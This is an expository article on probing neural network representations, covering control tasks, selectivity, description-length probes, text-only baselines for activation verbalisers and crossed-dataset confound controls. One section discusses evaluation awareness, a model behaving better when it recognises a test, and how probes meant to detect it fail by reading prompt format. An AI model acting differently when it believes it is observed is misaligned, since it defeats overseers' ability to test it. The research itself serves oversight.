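# Perturbation tests and confound controls for probes of neural network representations

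## Probes, directions and the claims made from them

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether they carry information about some property, such as the part of speech of a word or the sentiment of a review. The network stays frozen while the probe trains. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Researchers have since begun to use sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a sum of simpler parts, and steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. They use all three methods to make similar claims, such as that a certain direction in a language model's activations represents refusal or the past tense.

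A probe can score well even if the claim based on it is false. The probe may have memorised its training labels or picked up a confound, which is a factor that varies with the claimed property and could produce the result on its own. A steering vector may change the output only because it is long. Researchers distinguish these explanations with perturbation tests, which alter activations and record what happens, and confound controls, which repeat a measurement while holding a suspected alternative fixed.

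### Activations and probes

A language model cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers for each token at each layer. This vector is the activation, and it has anything from a few hundred to many thousands of dimensions. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the layers communicate through a running vector called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe each layer as two additions to it:

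h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the activation at any depth is the token embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. Information can therefore remain in the stream even if no later layer uses it.

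For a property with two values, such as past tense or not, a linear probe computes a score

s = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

where h is the activation, w holds one weight per dimension and b is a constant. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a probability. Training picks the w and b that give the correct labels the highest probability on a set of examples, and the researcher then measures accuracy on examples that the probe has not seen.

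Suppose activations had only three dimensions and training had produced w = (0.8, −0.6, 0) and b = −1. A sentence with the activation (2, −1, 0.5) scores 1.6 + 0.6 + 0 − 1 = 1.2, which gives a 77% probability of past tense. A sentence with the activation (0.5, 1, 3) scores 0.4 − 0.6 + 0 − 1 = −1.2, which gives 23%. The largest number in the second activation does not affect the score because its weight is zero. Many papers report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

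### Directions, steering and sparse autoencoders

The probe's weights also define a direction, a unit vector in activation space that is supposed to stand for the property. In the example, w already has length 1; otherwise one divides it by its length. Another common way to find a direction is to subtract the mean activation over examples without the property from the mean over examples with it. Both methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes a concept as a straight line in activation space and that position along the line gives the concept's strength. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation. It works for many concepts, but researchers have found some that lie on curved surfaces or spread over several interacting subspaces.

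Steering adds a multiple of a direction v while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv, where α is the dose. Adding 2w to the activation of the second sentence above changes it to (2.1, −0.2, 3) and raises its score from −1.2 to 0.8, a probability of 69%. The score rises by 2 because adding α times a unit vector raises the score along that vector by exactly α. The effect on what the model writes has to be measured. The usual measure of the change in its next-token predictions is the KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are the distributions before and after the intervention. It is zero when they are identical and grows as they become more different.

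A probe needs labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without them. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, with a fixed direction dᵢ and an activation value zᵢ that varies with the input. Training brings ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping most zᵢ at zero, either by penalizing their size or by setting all but the k largest to zero. Reported values of k commonly range from 32 to 150.

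Two numbers describe how sparse the result is. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, and a latent's firing frequency is the share of inputs on which it is active. The firing frequencies of all latents add up to L0, so an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64 has an average firing frequency of about 0.4%. Individual latents can be far from that average, and Barez and colleagues give 0.01% as one possible threshold below which a latent counts as dead. Training does not label the latents, so a person or another language model names each one afterwards from the inputs that activate it most, and these names need to be tested.

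### Cosine similarity in many dimensions

Researchers compare directions by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite directions. In a space with many dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so everyday intuition about angles is misleading.

Let u and v be random unit vectors in d dimensions. If we rotate the space so that u points along the first axis, the cosine between them is v₁, the first coordinate of v. Its distribution is symmetric about zero, so its mean is zero. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√d.

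The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, if directions spread evenly over the whole space. For the 384-dimensional embeddings in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), this is 0.051, or about 2.9 degrees either side of a right angle. For d = 768 it is 0.036, and *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a study of search models, calculates that only about 0.27% of random pairs have a cosine beyond ±0.108, three standard deviations. For d = 5120 it is 0.014, which would make a cosine of 0.1 between two directions in a large model very unlikely to arise by chance. However, the activations of trained networks do not spread evenly over the whole space, so this rule does not reliably show how unusual such a cosine is.

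### Four claims of increasing strength

Someone with a good probe score may want to say any of four things.

1. *Decodability*: one can predict the property from the activations.
2. *Specificity*: the probe reads that property, and not a correlate of it.
3. *Use*: the model's later layers draw on the information to produce the output.
4. *Representation*: the activation stands for the property, so that it can also get the property wrong.

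Researchers use the word "representation" for claims of different strengths, which hides the differences between them. In machine learning it often just means "activation". Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish three levels in how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers use the term: a state that carries information, a state that carries useful information or has a usable format, and a state that the system does use. At the lowest level, a person's heart rate represents their excitement because it carries information about it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers presumably want something narrower, an encoding that the system can exploit.

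Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must bear information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property on some input. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory and leaves open whether they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

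A representation has no definite content unless it can be wrong. Baker and colleagues imagine a brain area that responds in the same way to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. If carrying information were enough for representation, the area would be a faultless detector of "face or outlet". Saying that it mistakes outlets for faces requires an account of what the response is for, such as recognising other people. Philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) lists it among the things any theory of representation must address, along with the role of the downstream systems that use the representation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes the same situation in an artificial network that follows an algorithm almost perfectly but treats two different inputs as the same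 and so outputs the wrong label.

Each of Harding's criteria comes with a test. A representation meets the information criterion if some probe succeeds on unseen examples. To test for use, researchers alter the activation so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, while the predictions of probes for other properties stay roughly the same. They then check whether the output gets worse. (Removing a property until no probe of a given type can recover it is called erasure.) The specificity claim has no separate criterion and enters only through the requirement to leave other properties alone.

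The output also has to get worse in the expected way, however large the change is. A later version of the paper gives the example of a model that must choose a verb to follow a singular subject and assigns 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". If the model needed grammatical number and the intervention removes it, the split should move towards 50–50. If the model instead switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", it is still choosing the singular. This switch is the larger change by KL divergence, but it is no evidence that the model was using number.

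For misrepresentation, Harding supposes that BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone attributes the error to the model representing "waltzes" as a verb. The test shifts the activation until the part-of-speech probes classify the word as a noun, again without disturbing the rest. The explanation passes if the model then rates the sentence as more acceptable.

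### Why accuracy supports only the first claim

A probe's loss puts a lower bound on how much information an activation carries about a property. Let H(Z) be the uncertainty about the property Z before seeing the activation h, and H(Z|h) the uncertainty afterwards. The difference is the mutual information between Z and h. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss cannot be lower than H(Z|h), so the mutual information is at least H(Z) minus that loss. For example, if the property is a fair coin toss (1 bit) and the expected loss is 0.3 bits, the activation carries at least 0.7 bits about it. A high loss does not show that the information is absent. The output of the retina contains the identity of the object in view, but a linear decoder fails to recover it because the information is not in a format the decoder can use. A flexible probe may also have memorized the labels, so researchers subtract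 its accuracy on randomly assigned labels from its accuracy on the real ones and call the difference selectivity.

A probe's accuracy does not establish specificity, meaning that the probe reads the intended property rather than a correlated one. If two properties have the same value on every example in the dataset, a probe that reads one will be exactly as accurate as a probe that reads the other. Word frequency is a commonly suspected confound when probing for part of speech, because the two are correlated.

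A probe can predict a property that the model does not use. Belinkov points out that the probe and the model train separately, and that the model's own task has no effect on the probe once the model has supplied the activations. Deleting every later layer would leave the probe's accuracy unchanged. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which every example had the same value of a linguistic property, so the property was no help with the task, and found that probes could still learn to predict it.

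When a model misrepresents its input, accuracy can favor a less faithful probe, because it scores probes against the true label. If the model has mistaken a noun for a verb, a probe that faithfully reports this will output "verb" and be marked wrong.

### The logic of a control

To design a control, a researcher identifies a rival explanation for a result and builds a comparison that keeps the rival factor but removes the claimed meaning. The researcher then takes the same measurement on the original and the comparison. If the comparison does as well as the original, the rival explanation is sufficient and the result does not support the claim, though the claim may still be true. If the original does better, this rival explanation cannot account for the difference.

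*Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) reports a probe that predicts from the activations of Qwen3-32B whether one tool call depends on another when the model acts as an agent, completing a task by calling software tools. The probe's AUROC is 0.869, where chance is 0.5. Position could explain much of this score. In the study's customer-service tasks, an agent nearly always finds the user, then fetches the order, then changes or cancels it, so a call's place in the sequence helps predict whether it depends on another. A probe given only five numbers about position, with no access to the model, reached 0.792, about four fifths of the distance from chance to the full score. The architecture could also contribute, apart from anything the model learned. Probes on a copy of the network with random weights reached 0.755. The original probe scored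 higher than both baselines, but by much less than it exceeded chance.

A comparison can test a rival explanation only if it preserves the effect that explanation proposes. Suppose two directions in a model have a high cosine, and the rival explanation is that directions in this model tend to resemble each other anyway. The 1/√d rule cannot test this, because it assumes evenly spread random vectors, which lack that tendency. The study of search models used a permutation test instead. It took the differences between the embeddings of human-written passages and their machine-written counterparts, and flipped the sign of each difference at random. This preserves the lengths, the pairing and the uneven geometry, and removes only the consistent orientation from human to machine text.

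The choice of baseline can change the conclusion drawn from a cosine similarity. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared a direction for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with a direction for lying in six models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the cosine similarity between them was 0.437. That model's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between random directions would have a standard deviation of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, which puts 0.437 about 28 standard deviations above zero. A baseline of 500 permutations had a 95th percentile of 0.38, which the observed cosine exceeded by 0.06. In the other five models, the margin was between 0.09 and 0.24.

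## Control tasks and baselines that separate the probe from the representation

A probe is itself a trained model, so with enough weights and labelled examples it can learn a task that the network under study never learned. Part-of-speech tagging makes this easy, because most English words nearly always take the same tag. A probe can usually identify a word from its activation and output the tag that word had in training. Such a probe is highly accurate even if the network's activations only distinguish one word from another.

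### Random labels for word types

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how accurate a probe can become by memorising, using a control task that it can solve only that way. The real task assigns one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word token (one occurrence of a word in a text). For the control task, the researcher assigns a random tag to each word type (the word itself), matching the tag frequencies of the real data, and gives every token the tag of its type. If the word "love" is assigned the preposition tag, it counts as a preposition in every sentence. The researcher then trains a new probe of the same design on these labels, using the same activations. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

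A control task has to give every occurrence of a word the same random label. If each occurrence had its own random label, no probe could beat chance on new sentences, so the control would be uninformative.

Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with about 40,000 training sentences.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
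| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The five probes are almost equally accurate on the real task but differ widely in their capacity to memorise. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowers accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12.2 on the random ones, so most of the larger probe's capacity was unnecessary for tagging. The number of weights only partly explains the differences in memorisation. The last two probes in the table both have about 10,700 weights, but the one with a nonlinear hidden layer memorises far better. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the usual way to constrain a probe, lowered the selectivity of the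 two-layer probe from 4.2 to 3.4.

The results are harder to interpret on a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on. The control gives each word type one of three arbitrary rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word of the sentence. A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler bilinear probe reached 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. The first probe's extra 3.3 points on the real task could come from memorising or from syntactic information that the simpler probe cannot extract, and selectivity does not show which.

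Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes tag slightly better from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but their selectivity is 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps the probe on the real task as well as the control task. A version of ELMo with untrained upper layers gave 96.3%, close to the trained second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

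### What control accuracy measures

The labels of a control task are random, so it seems that the activations cannot encode them and that only the probe can produce the score. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, checked this by running one control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. They used two ordinary probes and a prompting method that trains a prefix of 200 artificial tokens so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag.

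| Probe | GPT-2: real | GPT-2: control | Random copy: real | Random copy: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Hidden-layer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

The hidden-layer probe lost 24 points on the control task when GPT-2's weights were randomized, although the probe's design stayed the same. Control accuracy therefore also depends on the representation, particularly on how easily a probe can tell words apart in it. A difference in selectivity between two layers or two models may come from either source.

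The two baselines also give conflicting results for the prompting method. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on GPT-2, at 19.8, which suggests that it memorises most. On the random copy it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.58%), which suggests that it learns least by itself. However, the prefix works through GPT-2's own layers, so randomising the weights disables the prompting method as well as the representation. Its low score on the random copy is therefore weaker evidence of little learning than the same score would be for a separate classifier.

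In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to the control task. The best solution to the task is a lookup table with no learned weights, which returns the label a word had in training and the most common label for any new word. A researcher who picks the probe with the highest selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise badly. Pimentel and colleagues ask why memorising should count against a probe, since people also learn the words of a language by memorising them. They add that the control removes ambiguity by always giving a word the same tag, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in English.

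Hewitt and Liang found that their hidden-layer probe often mistagged "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun. They suspect that the probe combined separate cues for "plural" and "proper noun" into a distinction that ELMo itself does not represent. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the hidden-layer probe makes fewer errors overall, so it is less likely to mislead. That reply is sound if the aim is to estimate how much information the activations contain, but Hewitt and Liang were asking how much the probe itself contributed to the tagging.

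### How much information an activation can contain

Pimentel and colleagues then show that the amount of information is a poor measure of a representation. Let T be the tag, S the sentence, R the activations that the network computes from S, and I mutual information. Computing R from S cannot add information about T, so I(T;S) ≥ I(T;R). A network will almost certainly give different sentences different activations, because its vectors can take far more values than there are sentences. One could then in principle recover S from R, and that step cannot add information either, so I(T;R) ≥ I(T;S) and the two quantities must be equal.

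BERT's activations therefore contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does. The same is true of any network, trained or untrained, that gives different sentences different activations. A perfect probe would measure how predictable the tags are from English sentences, and nothing about BERT.

They therefore measure information relative to a baseline. A control function c replaces each activation with something simpler, and the gain is the information lost by doing so:

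gain = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

Their control functions replace the activation with a vector that depends only on the word, so the gain measures what context adds. To estimate each term, they trained 50 probes and kept the one with the lowest loss, however complex, rather than the most selective one, because the lowest loss gives the tightest bound on the information.

In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag is 3.61 bits. Knowing the word's fastText vector, a standard word embedding, reduces it to 0.39 bits, and knowing its BERT activation reduces it to 0.23. BERT's gain over fastText is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. The gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages tested. In Turkish it was estimated at −0.13 bits, though the true gain can't be negative. The probes had too little data to learn everything that BERT's activations could in theory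 have taught them. For labelling grammatical relations, which depends more on context, the gain was positive in all eleven languages and largest in English, at 12.2%.

The negative estimates show why probing still has a purpose despite the theorem. Two representations can contain the same information and still differ in how easily a probe, or a later layer, can extract it. Pimentel and colleagues propose studying this ease of extraction but leave its definition to others.

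### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer one such definition. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe, sending a label to which it assigns probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, which is 0.15 bits at p = 0.9, 1 bit at 0.5 and 3.3 bits at 0.1. But Bob does not start with the probe, so the message must also include the bits he needs to obtain it. The total number of bits measures both how well the probe predicts the labels and how much effort that took.

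Voita and Titov compute this total in two ways. The variational code charges for the weights directly:

codelength = KL(β‖α) + average cost of the labels under β

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and β is the distribution after training. Weights that need little precision take few bits to encode, and training prunes units whose weights take more bits to encode than they save in encoding the labels.

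The online code sends the labels in blocks, without sending the probe's weights. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels with no probe, at log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits each. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, Alice uses hers to encode the next 0.1%, and both retrain on everything sent so far. The total number of labels sent roughly doubles at each step until Bob has them all. If the probe learns the pattern from few examples, the later labels take few bits each.

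They repeated the ELMo tagging experiment with a two-layer probe. On the bottom layer, which encodes words without context, the probe was more accurate on the control task's random tags (96.3%) than on the real tags (93.7%). The online codelength was still shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. On the first contextual layer, the gap widened to 96 kilobits compared with 515. Pruning reduced that probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random tags. Across ten probe designs on the bottom layer, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight cases, while codelength was shorter for the real task in all ten.

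Codelength partly addresses the complaint about memorising because it counts the weights or examples that memorising takes, though it does not penalise memorising itself. It also separates trained from random networks more clearly than accuracy does. In a second set of tagging experiments, probe accuracy was 97.8% on a trained first layer and 95.7% on a random one, while the online codelengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

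Codelength still depends on the choice of code. Voita and Titov emphasise that their two codes agree, but their results include an exception for coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. With the online code, the trained second layer has a shorter codelength than the random one (55 kilobits against 65). With the variational code, the random layer's is slightly shorter (54.3 kilobits against 56.8).

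### Properties that the task did not need

Selectivity and codelength cannot detect confounded labels or show whether the property was useful to the network. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested the second point by training models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using the single-valued training data mentioned earlier. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense. A probe read tense from one such model with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. None of the words that carried the property appeared in both the probe's training and test data, so memorising word types cannot explain the result.

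Much of the information came from the models' pretrained word vectors. When the models started from random word vectors instead, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and close to each other.

An experiment with synthetic data removed the effect of earlier training. The inputs were pairs of strings made of the letters a and b, and the task was to decide whether both strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c at a random place after the first letter in half of the strings. The c had no relation to the answer or to anything else in the data. The model solved the task perfectly, yet a probe detected the c with 90.3% accuracy, compared with 50.2% for the majority baseline. Models with fewer dimensions retained less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that networks retain such information when they have the capacity.

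They also tried to remove the information by training the model against a second classifier, which was trained to detect the c. In one run, that classifier ended at 47.8% accuracy, no better than guessing, but a new probe trained afterwards reached 95.3%. None of the settings they tried removed the c.

### Two controls for position in a chain of thought

Recent studies adapt the control task to whatever their own probes could exploit. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied activations from two language models as the models reasoned step by step in writing. The researchers copied each activation into a second run, in which the prompt asked for the answer alone, and labelled it "recovering" if that run gave the correct answer and "failed" otherwise. Across 25 tasks, linear probes predicted this label on unseen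 questions with a mean AUROC of 0.836 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The word-type control would help little here, because the obvious shortcut is position. Activations early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than late ones, so a probe could estimate an activation's position and predict the success rate at that position. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probe.

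The *origin control* gives all activations at one position the same random label, as Hewitt and Liang did for all occurrences of a word. It measures how well a probe can recognise positions and memorise an arbitrary label for each. The *within-position control* shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position in different questions. This preserves each position's success rate but breaks the link between labels and individual activations, so it measures how much a probe gains from the actual trend in success rate over positions.

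| Model | Probe | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The probes can thus recognise positions to some extent, but on average the real trend adds little to their scores. One exception is LLaMA on multistep arithmetic, where the probe scored 0.879 and the within-position control about 0.70, so position could account for about half of the probe's improvement over chance.

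All 50 probes beat their within-position controls, but one scored barely above chance. Qwen's probe for a causal judgement task scored 0.524, and its selectivity reached 0.042 only because its control happened to score below 0.5. Selectivity therefore needs to be read alongside the probe's own score.

Both controls also leave open the possibility that the probe detects easy questions, for which more activations recover the answer at every position. Shuffling labels between questions removes the link between labels and difficulty along with the pattern of interest, so such a probe would pass both tests. Shuffling labels within each question would test for this, but it would bring back the effect of position.

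### Text-only baselines for descriptions in words

Some newer methods replace the classifier with a second language model, called a verbaliser, which receives a target model's activations and describes them or answers questions about them. A verbaliser can memorise far more than an ordinary probe, and it starts with extensive knowledge of the world. The natural baseline is to give the same model the text that the target model was reading, without the activations, and ask it the same question. If it answers as well from the text alone, the benchmark cannot show that the verbaliser learned anything from the activations that it could not have got from the text.

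Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) compared two methods with a text-only baseline in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* Patchscopes inserts the activation of one token into the verbaliser without further training. LIT (Latent Interpretation Tuning) inserts the activations of all tokens and trains the verbaliser to answer questions about them. The benchmark asks for facts, such as the currency of a country that the text mentions. With Llama 3.1 8B as both the source of the activations and the verbaliser, LIT averaged 0.64, Patchscopes 0.38 and the text-only baseline 0.64. With Ministral 8B, the scores were 0.61, 0.27 and 0.68, in the same order.

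Equal scores do not prove that LIT works by recovering the input text, so they tested whether the text could be recovered from the activations. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from Llama's activations at layer 15, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. That copy answered 82% of the currency questions correctly, compared with 79% for LIT, and 76% of the questions about athletes' sports, compared with 84% for LIT. The activations therefore contain enough of the text to account for most of LIT's performance.

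A stricter test needs facts that only the target model has learned. Li and colleagues invented people with attributes such as a home country and a favourite food, and trained target models on their biographies. In the first version, the attributes matched the associations of each person's name, and LIT named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for the text-only baseline. When they shuffled the attributes among the people, LIT fell to 3%, because it had been guessing the country from the name rather than reading it from the activations. With wholly invented names and attributes, both methods and the baseline scored zero on every question.

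In the reverse test, the verbaliser was trained on the invented people and the target model was not. A faithful verbaliser should then score zero. LIT scored between 0.12 and 0.45 on the six attributes and Patchscopes between 0.24 and 0.50, so both attributed to the target model information that only the verbaliser had.

The zero scores are harder to interpret than these false positives, because a verbaliser could fail either because it does not use the activations or because the facts are not readable at that point in the network. In a related experiment with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe on the target's activations scored only 0.18 to 0.38 for people it had not been trained on, so there may have been little for any method to read.

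Later work has found cases where the activations do contribute. Activation oracles are verbalisers trained on a wider mix of tasks, including predicting the text around an activation. *Activation Oracles* reports that they can recover biographical facts and harmful tendencies fine-tuned into a target model, even when the input text does not contain them. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many other apparent successes to the oracle's own knowledge or to "text inversion", in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby text and answers from that.

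Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to train an oracle on questions that resist text inversion. A language model splits a chain of reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also show that a text-only comparison can be unfair to the oracle. When they asked why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from the last token's activation alone. It scored 2.10 from the activations of the last 50 tokens, above the baseline of Qwen3-8B answering from the full text.

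The same issue arises for natural language autoencoders, which train a verbaliser to describe an activation so that a second model can rebuild the activation from the description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds that the verbaliser's explanations draw on its own processing instead of the target model's. It also finds that these explanations and an activation oracle's answers about the same activations have only a minority of their concepts in common.

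*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) rules out text inversion by keeping the text fixed and changing the model. It gives the same text to three fine-tuned copies of one base model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it. A verbaliser trained only on the base model produces a different answer for each copy. Since the text is identical, the differences must come from the activations. However, training a model to hint at a single word probably leaves an unusually strong trace, so the result does not show that a verbaliser would detect a weaker one.

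## Separating the claimed property from its correlates in the data

A simple, highly selective probe can still detect a correlate of the intended property instead of the property itself. Suppose a researcher wants a probe for property A, and property B has the same value as A on 95% of the examples. A probe that detects only B, without error, will have 95% accuracy on the labels for A.

To tell whether a probe detects the claimed property A or a correlated property B, researchers need examples on which the two differ. Held-out examples from the same dataset do not help, because A and B agree there as often as in the training data. Researchers can instead remove B from the inputs while keeping A the same, or build a crossed dataset, which contains every combination of A and B.

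### Parsing sentences made of nonsense words

Syntactic probes are trained to recover a sentence's parse tree, the set of grammatical links between its words, from a model's activations. In ordinary text, the meanings of words help predict these links. A probe that has learned that "drink" and "water" often go together can link them without using any grammar.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed cues from word meaning that could help a probe predict syntax. In English test sentences with known parse trees, they replaced many of the words with pseudowords of the same grammatical type, producing sentences such as "I povicated your briticists very much". The endings and word order still show the grammar, so the correct tree is unchanged. They trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences and tested them on both the original and altered test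 sentences.

One probe predicts the syntax tree directly, and its score is the percentage of links it gets right. On nonsense sentences this score fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, though BERT still beat a baseline of context-free word vectors by 20.4 points. The other probe predicts how many links separate each pair of words, and its score is the correlation with the true distances. On nonsense sentences, BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words shrank by 53% on this score, from 0.078 to 0.037. RoBERTa's lead shrank by 77%, and GPT-2 scored slightly below a rule that links each word to its neighbour (0.580 against 0.584).

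The drop shows that the probes had relied partly on meaning. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the models lack syntax, because probes trained on ordinary text had no reason to ignore meaning. A fairer test would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but there were too few pseudowords to do this. Some of the drop may also have come from changes in the activations unrelated to meaning, because the models had rarely or never seen the pseudowords.

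### Evaluation awareness: context crossed with format

A language model has evaluation awareness if it distinguishes tests from ordinary use (deployment). This matters for safety because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in deployment. Researchers have looked for this awareness with probes, typically using benchmark questions to represent evaluation and user chats to represent deployment. However, benchmark questions also have a distinctive format, such as four lettered options.

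*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) crossed context (evaluation or deployment) with format (benchmark or casual). Deployment prompts in benchmark format are normally missing, so Devbunova used a language model to rewrite real user requests as benchmark questions. The casual evaluation prompts were the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning benchmark.

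Length was another possible shortcut, since the median benchmark prompt had 248 characters and the median user chat had 113. Devbunova sorted the benchmark prompts into 30 length bins and drew an equal number of chats for each bin, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind. This matched the lengths of the two cells used in standard training, but the MuTual lines were still shorter and the rewritten requests slightly longer.

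The probes were logistic regressions on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and casual user chats, while the paired probe was trained on all four cells. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Context and format | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
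| Evaluation, benchmark | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Evaluation, casual | MuTual | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Deployment, casual | ShareGPT | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Deployment, benchmark | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe classified prompts almost entirely by format. It labeled 94.5% of the reformatted user requests "evaluation" and missed every casual evaluation prompt. Rewriting the user requests in formal academic prose, without the benchmark template, had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the template rather than the tone.

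In the first version of the rewritten prompts, the rewriting model had accidentally added answers to some of them. The standard probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites in that version as "evaluation", which understated the problem. After Devbunova removed the answers, the figure rose to 94–95%.

Devbunova interprets the paired probe's results as success in learning context, but a probe that recognised ShareGPT content in any format would produce the same results. Both deployment cells come from ShareGPT, a collection of user chats, and neither evaluation cell does. The test could not separate the two explanations because it used a random 20% of the pooled data, where source predicts context perfectly, as it does in training. The score of 100% on MuTual is suspicious because the opening line of a dialogue contains little to show that it belongs to a test.

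Casual evaluation prompts from a benchmark that supplied no training data would show whether the probe detects context or source. A probe that detects context should classify them as evaluation, while one that detects source has no basis for doing so. A matching set of user requests from a chat collection also absent from the training data would check that the probe does not label all unfamiliar text as evaluation.

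Devbunova's data include a case close to the one needed to decide between the explanations. The paired probe was also tested on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two safety benchmarks of harmful requests in mostly free-form text. It classified all of them as "deployment". This favours the source explanation, but Llama may itself have represented these prompts as real requests, and "deployment" would then be the correct output for a probe of its awareness.

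### Labels that do not match what the model recognised

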